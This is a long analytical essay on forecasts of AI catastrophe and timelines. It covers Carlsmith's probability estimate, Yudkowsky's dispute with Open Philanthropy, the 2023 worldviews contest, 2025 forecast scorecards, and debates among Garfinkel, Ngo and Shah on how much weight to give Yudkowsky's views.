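Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk of catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He gave a 65% chance that it would become feasible to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, and an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than tempting but unsafe ones, and a 65% chance that some unsafe ones would seek power on a damaging scale. He gave a 40% chance that this would end in humanity's complete loss of power, and a 95% chance that this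 loss would be an existential catastrophe. The product of the six probabilities is about 5%.

Yudkowsky calls this a "multiple stage fallacy". He argues that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. People are reluctant to write down 95%, and when they estimate a later step, they often don't fully assume that the earlier ones have happened, which would usually make it more likely. Six steps at 60% each give a combined probability of less than 5%, while six at 90% give 53%.

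Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the dispute has to be about Carlsmith's individual figures. Modest changes to them make a large difference to the result. If he had put 80% wherever he put 65%, and 60% wherever he put 40%, his answer would have been about 18%. In May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. This suggests that he too came to think the first answer was too low, though it doesn't show that he had committed a fallacy.

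### Yudkowsky's challenge to insiders

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (20 December 2025), Yudkowsky asked people who had been inside these organisations to correct him. He had been criticising the organisations in private and felt guilty that they had no chance to answer. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented Open Philanthropy's view, and that MIRI should work from those premises if it wanted funding.

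He wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people with a median timeline shorter than thirty years or a risk estimate above 10% had been able to direct substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He would not accept as sufficient evidence that the organisation had tolerated dissent or that its employees had published dissenting posts. He was also unimpressed by public statements that gave AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared these to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who tells passengers, just as they start looking for the lifeboats, that the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

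The fullest answers came in the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The researcher who had defended Cotra's method agreed that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation around 2020, a median timeline of about thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin would be fair. But he thought these beliefs had made little difference to its grants for technical research, because funders almost always prefer to prepare for short timelines and high risk, where their money can change more.

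Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work designed for shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and said Open Philanthropy would not have given the cause such high priority without that belief. Shlegeris had found Carlsmith's report silly at the time and believed most people working on the grants had higher risk estimates.

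Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, said he had spent a lot of time asking what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. In 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He now puts it at more than 50% by about 2031. He accepted that his old timelines might have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was, but denied that a poor forecast implies poor decisions. A trader deciding whether to buy a share, and how to protect himself if he is wrong, can often do without a full set of probabilities for its future price. Karnofsky thought that doing what people with the shortest timelines wanted would often have been worse, since many of them wanted less work on policy.

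Other evidence dates from just before ChatGPT. In August 2022 Karnofsky said publicly that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on takeoff speeds that implied shorter timelines than Cotra's. It appeared two months after ChatGPT, but an engineer who had worked on it said that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that Davidson had all but finished the report before ChatGPT's release.

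These answers rebut the claim about funding better than the claim about beliefs. Karnofsky's 2016 post, published long before the dispute, shows that the possibility of early AI affected how Open Philanthropy divided its money. The rest of the evidence is mostly the recollection of people with an interest in the answer, since Open Philanthropy paid Karnofsky and funded Shlegeris's group. Yudkowsky's complaint was that they thought early AI unlikely, and people can think that while preparing for a 10% chance of AI within twenty years. He replied that funders who say they probably have decades, but want some papers written just in case, get papers that do more harm than good.

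Grantees may also have told the funder what it wanted to hear. Yudkowsky thought they knew "where their bread is buttered". The researcher from the funded lab remembered someone at Open Philanthropy refusing to give him their opinion on a question because they didn't want grantees to adopt it. He found this frustrating, and admitted that researchers might have conformed anyway. He thought people deferred to the organisation mainly because they considered its staff good thinkers. He said the rationalist community deferred to Yudkowsky in much the same way, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

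Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but wanted to keep this quiet, because they feared others would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If the recollection is accurate, the public could have got the impression of longer timelines than some of the funder's advisers held. That would support Yudkowsky's complaint about what the organisation promoted but weaken his complaint about what it believed.

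### Oxford's dates and Yudkowsky's

Yudkowsky's accusation also covered "Oxford EA", and the evidence against him is stronger there. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, ran an exercise with well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Without seeing the others' answers, each participant drew a curve showing the chance that human-level AI would arrive by each year. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

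The middle of the eight medians is 2034, seventeen years after the exercise, and Ord was one of those who chose it. Six of the eight were well under thirty years away. Ord thinks the dates have held up well, and 2034 is within the range that forecasters now discuss, although nobody can score it yet. The exercise did not include Bostrom, and it is not evidence about who controlled funding. Ord's published risk estimate for AI was 10%, exactly the threshold Yudkowsky had set.

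The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky named as a typical Oxford effective altruist, said he had been wrong about timelines in 2017 but was not representative of the others. He remembered a scare that year, when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AI might be five years away. They were right about the importance of scaling existing methods, but their date was too early.

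Yudkowsky's dates may be too early as well. He had never published a forecast, so one commenter inferred his dates from two remarks. In 2017 he bet Caplan that the world would end by 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of reaching kindergarten, which would be in 2028. The commenter gave him a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI killing everyone, and guessed that Cotra's 2020 forecast implied about 2056 for an AI able to do so. By these estimates, Yudkowsky will have done better if such an AI arrives before 2037, and Cotra if it arrives later. The commenter thought there was a 55% chance that it would arrive by 2037, and so considered Yudkowsky only slightly ahead.

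That comparison is imprecise on both sides. The Caplan bet was partly a loan, so it is weak evidence of Yudkowsky's median. But the dividing year favours Cotra, because the midpoint between 2029 and 2056 is about 2042. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than publishing a lot of wrong numbers. The commenter thought this unfair to Cotra, because Yudkowsky had repeatedly attacked people who expected AI around 2050 but had criticised those who expected it within a few years much less.

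Yudkowsky said he had long told people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". He had disliked the title *AI 2027* because he thought its authors would lose credibility when 2027 came, but he hadn't complained because he didn't expect anyone to listen. A member of the team replied that they had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had asked. Yudkowsky noted this as a possible error of his.

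Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, defended Cotra differently, pointing out that her date was for an economy growing at 20–30% a year. He still thought a median of about 2050 was reasonable for that, though his own was 2045. Another commenter objected to calling any of these estimates "bad" when neither transformative AI nor the catastrophe has happened. Strictly, the commenter is right that the forecast has not failed, but a forecast can lose support before its date arrives, and Cotra and Karnofsky have both moved to much earlier dates.

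### The prize contest

As one piece of evidence that anyone can check, Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy's contest for essays that might change its views on AI "predictably awarded all of the money" to those arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. He compared such essays to telling Stalin that the country needs two Stalins, because both criticise people in power by asking them to go further in a direction they already favour.

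Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed six winners, chosen from 135 entries, who shared $225,000. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within thirty years. The other went to a rebuttal of the idea that human evolution shows AI's abilities will jump suddenly. The remaining winners included one essay arguing that AI is less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default and another arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its own views.

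So Yudkowsky counted correctly. The nearest thing to an exception is an essay by Zach Freitas-Groff, who compared AI with earlier technologies, newly dominant species and other precedents. His average estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combined the comparisons. But he also found that AI might well come to control a sizeable share of humanity's resources, and he ended up thinking AI was more important than he had before.

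In the comments, Schukraft said it should not be surprising that the best challenges to the funder's views were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder was. That doesn't explain why nobody won by arguing that the risk was higher. At least one entrant, Marius Hobbhahn, tried to move the judges the other way by submitting disagreements with Cotra's report that lead to shorter timelines.

Whether six sceptical winners suggest that the judges were biased depends on how many of the strong entries were sceptical. If half were, this result would happen by chance about once in 64 contests. If four in five were, it would happen about a quarter of the time. Open Philanthropy did not publish this breakdown. The contest also took place in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it falls outside the period Yudkowsky had asked about. He gave no record of having predicted the result in advance.

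Some of the winning essays had obvious problems. "'Dissolving' AI Risk" combined forecasters' probabilities for each step towards catastrophe and multiplied the results. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that this treats the steps as independent, although a person who gives a high probability for one step usually gives high probabilities for the rest. Suppose one forecaster puts each of six steps at 90% and another puts each at 30%. Averaging their answers for each step gives 60%, and multiplying across the six steps gives less than 5%. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers first gives 53% and nearly zero, which average 27%.

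Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse every argument, and that the winning essays had not changed their views much. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, feared that people would defer to the prizes anyway because of the funder's high status. Yudkowsky's test leaves out this kind of influence, since a funder can make a view respectable without holding it.

### What outside forecasters expected

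Yudkowsky suspected that outside forecasters had also tried to please Open Philanthropy. He cited superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, who he said had given an AI only a 1% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. A commenter checked the Persuasion Tournament's report and found that the superforecasters had given it at least 5%. Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament, although it recommended $6.3 million for the organizing institute's later research two months after the tournament ended.

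The tournament's forecasts of training costs are stronger evidence against him. In 2020 Cotra expected somebody to spend $1 billion training a single AI system by 2025. Two years later, the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. If the superforecasters had wanted to agree with Open Philanthropy, they would have given much higher figures.

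Yudkowsky replied that a bureaucracy that likes to look daring might secretly prefer critics who are more cautious than it is. The commenter pointed out that someone could as easily argue the reverse, since more extreme forecasters would have made Open Philanthropy look moderate. Yudkowsky then moved somewhat towards the simpler explanation, that the superforecasters were honest and even worse at forecasting AI than Open Philanthropy. Cotra expected powerful AI later than Yudkowsky did, but earlier than most of the people a newcomer might have consulted in 2020 or 2022.

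### The scorecards of 2026

Forecasts for 2025 are easier to judge because the year is over. At the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest began collecting predictions from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals with short timelines and high estimates of AI risk. Epoch AI analysed the results with the survey's organisers.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
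| RE-Bench: machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

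The forecasters predicted AI performance on tests of ability well, but they expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned and more public concern than there was. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, which it did. So people who were unusually confident in rapid progress still underestimated some of its effects.

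The survey provides less evidence about long timelines. Forecasters who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's test results accurately and still be wrong by decades about what those results will lead to.

*AI 2027* made more specific predictions. In February 2026, two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded those for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at 58–66% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, happens during 2027. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become about 32, so takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, they moved takeoff to between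 mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Counting each prediction separately, rather than grouping them by category, raises the average pace to 75%, though the authors thought this a worse measure. Their clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where they had predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025. No model had reached that score by the end of the year. Another grade may be too harsh. The AI Futures Project commented that the authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025, so real progress during the year looked smaller against their starting figure.

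Dylan Matthews takes a generous view of the forecasts. As a journalist in 2015, he warned that worries about AI were distracting effective altruists from helping the world's poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls that warning an obvious mistake and says he now trusts the people who were worried then "much, much more". He mainly credits them with taking AI seriously, since they disagreed among themselves about the danger. He also works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and his best examples are people whose bets on AI turned out well.

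Matthews also praises *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. He says most of its predictions turned out right. A stricter scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as open or too early to grade.

Matthews's best evidence is the AI Digest survey, in which Cotra came third and the forecaster Peter Wildeford fourteenth. A forecaster picked at random would finish in the top three less than 1% of the time, so Cotra's result is impressive, even though Matthews could choose his examples after seeing the ranking. Cotra also made the 2050 forecast, so her result is a reason not to judge a forecaster by one famous number. In comments collected under *Ajeya Cotra*, she says her timelines have become much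 shorter and that she now defers a lot to engineers at Redwood Research and METR.

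## How much weight a track record should carry

These audits show that Yudkowsky was wrong about nanotechnology, saw early that AI mattered, and was closer than Christiano on Olympiad mathematics. To decide how far to move towards his 99% estimate, a reader also needs a rule for how much weight to give that record. In June 2022, commenters on Garfinkel's post disagreed about the rule at least as much as about the record.

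### Averaging probabilities

The simplest rule is a weighted average. The reader lists the people whose opinions she will count, herself included, and gives each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. She multiplies each person's probability by their weight and adds the results:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Suppose everyone on her list puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, except for one founder who puts it at 99%. If she gives the founder 10% of the weight, she gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 99, or about 19%. If she gives him 30%, she gets about 37%. Each extra percentage point of weight raises her answer by nearly a point. Whether he says 99% or 99.99% hardly matters, since at 30% of the weight she gets about 37% either way.

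If she instead averages the logarithms of the odds, and a founder has 30% of the weight, her estimate becomes 46% when the founder says 99% and 77% when the founder says 99.99%. The plain average is safer with Yudkowsky, because his figure varies depending on who reports it.

The weight given to each person's view should depend on their accuracy. If people's errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, the standard result in statistics is that each person's weight should be proportional to one over the square of their typical error. A founder whose typical error is half as large as everyone else's should get four times as much weight as each of the others. On a panel with twelve others, he would hold four shares out of sixteen, or 25%.

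In this example, the founder is twice as accurate as any one of the other twelve, but their average is more accurate than he is. A commenter on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* made the same point about Yudkowsky. Even if he has the best record of any individual, his views differ greatly from those of other experts, and a group's combined view is normally more accurate than its best member. To give him more weight than all of them together, a reader needs evidence that he is more accurate than their combined view.

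The founder's weight rises if the others make the same mistakes. Suppose half the variance in each of the twelve people's errors comes from something they share, such as a report they have all read. Averaging removes most of the other half but none of the shared half, so the founder's proper weight rises from 25% to 68%. This assumes that his errors are independent of theirs, which is doubtful when most of them learned the subject partly from him. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI risk, so we can't calculate what Yudkowsky's weight should be, but it depends on how independent the other experts are as well as on how good he is.

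### Equal weights and the claims of pioneers

Garfinkel's post recommended giving Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. In the comments, he compared Yudkowsky with "the next dozen people you might be inclined to defer to" and added that readers should allow for a possible upward bias in Yudkowsky's estimates. If those twelve people each say 10% and Yudkowsky says 99%, the equally weighted average is about 17%. Giving Yudkowsky three times the weight of each of the others raises the average to about 28%.

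Garfinkel called averaging the informed pool "far-from-optimal", because some people deserve more weight than others. The result of equal weighting also depends heavily on who is in the pool. One commenter complained that the discussion had overlooked Nate Soares, who came to AI safety much later than Yudkowsky and arrived at roughly the same risk estimate. Including Soares separately would raise the pool's estimate from 17% to 23%. Another commenter answered that someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky about the risk was unlikely to end up running MIRI, so Soares's agreement adds little independent evidence.

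The main argument for giving Yudkowsky's views extra weight is that he was a pioneer. One commenter thought that he was the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, and that he had remained among the top ten since. The commenter later decided that Bostrom had probably been slightly better. The same commenter, or another with similar views, compared Yudkowsky to the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw the atomic bomb and its danger years before others did, but also predicted that the Nazis would win the war.

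Garfinkel would defer slightly more to pioneers, partly because they have had longer to think, but he didn't regard being first as a sign of being well calibrated. For example, the first person to take the Covid lab-leak theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge today of whether it is true.

Another commenter pointed out that a person biased towards expecting doom will spend more time looking for dangers, and so may well find a real one that others have missed. Finding it does little to show that the person is unbiased. This seems right. Yudkowsky deserves credit for identifying early a danger that many researchers now take seriously, but he could have done so even if he tends to exaggerate.

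A commenter gave a better reply to Garfinkel's argument that Yudkowsky would be just as reliable if a magnetic storm had spread his unpublished ideas. The commenter objected that Yudkowsky chose to publish his ideas because he believed, correctly, that they were important. If a storm had spread them instead, he would not have made that judgement and would deserve no credit for it. Readers would also lack the evidence that many intelligent people had examined his arguments and come to agree. Influence can therefore be evidence of good judgement about what matters, but it is weak evidence about whether the chance of extinction is 20% or 99%.

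It isn't always clear who the pioneer was. A commenter quoted a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally, an early version of what the field now calls the orthogonality thesis. But a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses terms that Yudkowsky had defined in his debate with Hanson.

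### What scoring misses

Ngo thought equal weighting was plainly wrong. He believed that very few people produce important new ideas, and that such people are rarer than they seem in hindsight, because it is hard to imagine how many foolish things one would have said in Yudkowsky's place. He thought others had cleaner records mainly because they had never made big claims. He accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and then give the corrected view a lot of weight.

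The Brier score shows what he was worried about. Suppose three out of a hundred startling claims about technology are true. A sceptic gives every claim a 1% chance. An enthusiast gives ten claims, including all three true ones, a 90% chance and the other ninety a 1% chance. The sceptic's average score is 0.030 and the enthusiast's is 0.057. Lower scores are better, so the enthusiast looks about half as good.

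A funder would still get more from the enthusiast. The sceptic can't help her choose which claims to investigate, but the enthusiast's ten include all three that came true. She can also correct for his overconfidence by reading each of his 90% figures as 30%, the share of his ten that came true. His score then becomes 0.021, which is better than the sceptic's.

To make that correction, however, she had to know how often his bold claims come true. Yudkowsky has too few resolved predictions for anyone to work this out, so Ngo's rule depends on a number that nobody has. The example also favors the enthusiast because the funder in it is looking for promising claims. Garfinkel thought the community was past that stage, since it had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the probability was nearer 5% or 99%. An overconfident forecaster can do harm on that question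 if people don't correct for the overconfidence.

Ngo also objected to judging people by their stated probabilities because some people report their independent impressions, while others report all-things-considered views. The second group will usually score better, even if they have nothing of their own to contribute. If readers then defer to whoever scores best, they will defer to people who are themselves deferring, and original thinkers will lose influence. Ngo added that it is hard to tell from the outside whether Yudkowsky is badly calibrated or merely reports his independent impression where others would not. If he is badly calibrated, a reader should lower his 99% before averaging it with other estimates, but if it is an independent impression, she can leave it alone because the averaging will moderate it.

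One commenter argued that people deserve extra credit for being very confident when they are right. In the commenter's example, most mathematicians believe 5 + 5 = 10, but a sizeable minority believe it is 11. Someone who says that it is 10 and that anyone who disagrees is simply wrong should get more credit than someone who says it is probably 10 and calls for humility. The commenter was defending Yudkowsky's certainty about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that all possible outcomes of a measurement happen.

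Scoring rules do work this way, but they give very little extra credit for extreme confidence. Another commenter gave a made-up example in which the evidence for many-worlds justified 99.9% confidence and Yudkowsky had said 99.99999%. On the logarithmic measure used for the Olympiad forecast, he would score about 0.001 bits better than the more careful figure if he was right, and about 13 bits worse if he was wrong. Similarly, a founder who puts AI risk at 99.99% instead of 99% risks serious damage to his record for almost no gain, and so does a reader who copies him.

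### Whether the weight changes decisions

Ngo also argued that people worry too much about the exact weight. He used an example Shah had brought up, an organisation dedicated to solving Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more research. Ngo reasoned that its value depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. He supposed that Yudkowsky thinks this is 90% likely, while Ngo himself thinks it is 10% likely.

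A funder who deferred entirely to Yudkowsky would value the organisation nine times as highly as one who deferred entirely to Ngo. Ngo thought the difference would be smaller in practice. If the funder treats Yudkowsky as just another researcher, and all the other researchers agree with Ngo, her estimate is about 0.1. If she halves Yudkowsky's 90% to allow for overconfidence and gives him 30% of the weight, it is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.205. These estimates differ by a factor of about two, which Ngo considered small compared with a grantmaker's other uncertainties.

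If the funder needs only a single number, correcting Yudkowsky's probability has almost the same effect as cutting his weight. If she leaves his 90% alone and gives him 15% of the weight instead of 30%, she gets 0.22. Ngo's proposal differs noticeably from lowering the weight only when she has to use more of Yudkowsky's thinking than one probability. Halving his probability is also a crude correction. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim gives its opposite 10%, and halving both makes them add up to 50% instead of 100%. If she reduces his odds from 9:1 to 3:1 instead, his probability becomes 75% and her answer about 0.3.

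Halving the probability that Yudkowsky is right can matter when a project might backfire. Suppose a policy does one unit of good if he is right and one unit of harm if he is wrong. If the probability that he is right is 90%, the policy's expected value is 0.8. At 45%, it is −0.1, so a funder should oppose the policy. A commenter thought that many important grants were like this, especially in nuclear policy, where every strategy might make war more likely or worse. Ngo knew little about nuclear policy, but he thought that in alignment, altruists should avoid such finely balanced projects.

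Shah disagreed more fundamentally. He thought his differences with Yudkowsky often changed the value of a project by several orders of magnitude. In the pandemic example, a 99.99% chance of death by AI makes other work 10,000 times less valuable. He also considered what newcomers to alignment should read. He guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of existing papers less than a 1% chance of helping someone become an effective researcher, while Shah himself would give it more than 50%.

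The 99.99% was Shah's guess at Yudkowsky's view, based on figures he had heard second-hand. Ngo put Yudkowsky's actual estimate at around 95%, and thought Yudkowsky cites numbers like 99.99% for the chance of doom "without miracles", meaning if none of his claims turns out too pessimistic. At 95%, the value of the pandemic work falls by a factor of 20 instead of 10,000, which Shah thought was still large enough to support his argument.

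However, the pandemic example has these huge effects only if someone adopts Yudkowsky's estimate outright. A funder who gives his estimate 30% of the weight, and the rest to people who put the risk of not surviving AI at 10%, would estimate a 63% chance of survival, compared with 90% if she ignored him. The pandemic work therefore loses 30% of its value, whether he puts the risk at 99% or 99.99%. It would lose 90% only if she gave him about nine-tenths of the weight.

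Averaging offers no such protection when a founder thinks a project is enormously valuable. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would consider the health organisation about 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work, because with more energy Yudkowsky might reduce the risk by ten percentage points, while the rest of the field could manage only a hundredth of a point. Shah himself thought the organisation was 10 to 100 times less important than the rest of the field. Suppose a funder takes 30 as Shah's figure, and gives Yudkowsky's estimate 10% of the weight and Shah's 90%. If she averages the ratios of the organisation's value to the field's, the organisation comes out about 100 times as valuable. If she averages the inverse ratios, the field comes out 27 times as valuable. Measuring everything in percentage points of extinction risk would avoid this contradiction, but most of the organisation's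 estimated value might still come from the estimate of the one person who made the largest claim for it.

Shah also correctly pointed out a flaw in Ngo's calculation. Suppose one person is 70% sure that the advocates of deworming children are right and another is 50% sure. By Ngo's method, their estimates of the value of deworming can differ by only a factor of 1.4. The method leaves out how much good each of them thinks deworming does if the advocates are right, which is what most arguments about charity concern. Ngo's factor of two is a difference in the probability of being right, and it becomes a difference in value only if everyone agrees on what is at stake.

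### Dividing resources among worldviews

Ngo answered that people should stop averaging probabilities in such cases. He developed this view at length in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022), written in July, a few weeks after the exchange with Shah. He uses "worldview" to mean a body of beliefs that yields opinions on its own, such as a scientific paradigm, a moral theory or one person's outlook. Ideally, a person would merge all the worldviews she finds credible into one. Ngo's proposal is for the common case where she lacks the time or understanding to do that.

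He illustrates the trouble with averaging with the example of a student who is thinking of applying to MIT. On one worldview she will very likely get in and regret going, while on another she has almost no chance of getting in but would love it there. Suppose her chance of admission is 90% and the value of attending is −2 on the first worldview, and they are 10% and +10 on the second. The effort of applying counts as −1.5. Both worldviews imply that she shouldn't apply, since she would expect to lose 3.3 on the first and 0.5 on the second. But if she averages the chances to 50% and the values to +4, she expects to gain 0.5 and applies.

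Ngo acknowledged that averaging only the final values avoids this mistake. But he thought that people seldom do this, and that this better method has its own problem when worldviews involve different values. Multiplying all of one person's values by 1,000 doesn't change that person's choices, but it makes their values outweigh everyone else's when they are added up. Anyone convinced that something of astronomical value is at stake could dominate every decision in the same way.

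He therefore recommends combining actions instead. A decision-maker estimates how good each worldview's advice has been, then works out what she would do and which decisions would matter most if she believed it completely. She then gives each worldview a share of her resources or influence over certain decisions. The process resembles a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate with votes in proportion to its weight, and delegates trade influence over the decisions they care about least for influence over those they care about most.

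Suppose a foundation has $10 million and gives Yudkowsky's worldview 20% of the weight, a more moderate view of AI risk 50%, and a view that pandemics are the greater danger 30%. Its staff spend $2 million as Yudkowsky's arguments imply they should. They might try to copy human brains onto computers before anyone builds human-level AI, or pay influential people to spend a week studying the arguments, both of which Shah mentioned. They still spend $3 million on pandemics, although on Yudkowsky's view that is almost worthless. His share is the same whether he says 95% or 99.99%, because it depends on the quality of his advice and not on the size of his claims.

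Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview a credence of perhaps 15 or 20%, up from 10% at the start of the exchange. He estimated that he would give an arbitrary critic of effective altruism well under 0.1% of his deference.

Shah thought this was a reasonable way to defer but said the weights still mattered, because cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget. Ngo replied that the alignment field didn't know how to use more money. Shah answered that people and political influence are also scarce. If a group introduces 20% of newcomers to alignment through Yudkowsky's ideas instead of 10%, twice as many may end up working on his research problems.

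They also disagreed about how to set the weights. Ngo wanted to judge people by the results of their past advice, because someone can predict well and still be a poor guide. He imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly foresees that computing power will drive AI progress but believes that nobody can affect the future. This Kurzweil would make excellent forecasts but have no useful advice. Shah agreed that past advice would be the better measure if anyone could assess it. He rated it 7 out of 10 for how closely it tracks a person's future impact and 1 out of 10 for how easy it is to judge. He gave stated beliefs 3 and 5 on the same scales, which is why he thought Garfinkel's audit was worth having.

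Yudkowsky's case shows how hard it is to judge advice. Ngo thought the case fairly easy to judge, since people began technical work on alignment much earlier because of Yudkowsky. Shah agreed that his influence had probably been good, but had heard several machine learning researchers dismiss the whole subject as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". Bostrom might have written *Superintelligence* without Yudkowsky, whose forceful style might also have led people to work on the wrong problems. Judging his advice requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, which is harder than checking his predictions against what did happen.

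Dividing resources also works badly when worldviews imply opposite actions. If one implies that a funder should slow AI development and another that she should speed it up, splitting the budget funds efforts that work against each other. Ngo expected such conflicts to be rarer in practice than in simple examples, since there are usually many things to do and some compromise is available. He admitted that nobody had a formal method for finding that compromise, and that delegates who understood one another well might resort to threats.

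A reader also objected that Ngo had started from the wrong picture, because most worldviews have strong implications about only a few things. Yudkowsky's arguments might strongly imply that a certain alignment method will fail, but imply little about next year's AI revenues. Someone deferring to several thinkers can therefore often merge their models without any bargaining, using each model where it has definite implications. She would then give Yudkowsky a different weight on each question, which his uneven record also supports. But where two models strongly imply contradictory things, as Yudkowsky's and Christiano's do about takeoff, she still needs some way to choose.

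### Where they agreed

Ngo and Garfinkel both rejected copying Yudkowsky's literal probabilities. Ngo wrote that he and Shah agreed on this because they both thought Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident. The commenter who had ranked Yudkowsky first in the world for the decade to 2014 similarly advised that a reader might move towards Yudkowsky's view and conclude that humanity is probably doomed, but should not assign that a 99% probability.

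Ngo had offered a choice between giving Yudkowsky less weight and giving weight to a corrected version of his worldview. Shah asked why Ngo had left out a third option, giving significant weight to Yudkowsky's actual worldview, and said he would be inclined to do that himself if he had no expertise in AI. Ngo answered that neither he nor Garfinkel was advocating it. Shah suspected that many of Garfinkel's readers were doing it anyway, which is understandable, since a newcomer would need to know a good deal about the subject to judge how much to correct an expert's estimate.

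A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI separated two quantities that the others had mostly conflated, how much a person defers overall and how much of that deference goes to Yudkowsky. He thought that Yudkowsky should get a relatively large share, but that people in effective altruism were deferring far too much to everyone, including Yudkowsky. If a reader gives other people's views 80% of the weight in forming her own, and gives Yudkowsky 30% of that, his views get 24% of the total weight. If she cuts her overall deference to 40% and raises his share of it to half, his views get 20%, so she relies on him less even though she gives him more weight relative to other experts.

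## Norms against deference and the case for deferring

### Argument and authority

Yudkowsky warned his readers against deference more than fourteen years before Garfinkel cautioned them about deferring to Yudkowsky. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he accepts that an expert's opinion is evidence, but argues that it adds very little once a listener fully knows the expert's reasons. If a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each make a surprising claim about rocks, the geologist deserves more belief. If both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage.

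The argument rests on conditional independence. Yudkowsky imagines a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and should still say 90% after learning that it is night, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Yudkowsky thinks experts are connected to the truth in a similar way. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and the arguments convince the experts. So for a listener who knows the whole argument,

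P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

In words, the claim is as probable given the argument alone as it is given the argument and the expert's opinion together.

People don't need to defer to an expert on algebra they can check themselves. Yudkowsky once found a small error in a book by the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty years more experience than he did. Anyone who can follow the correction can see who is right without comparing their experience.

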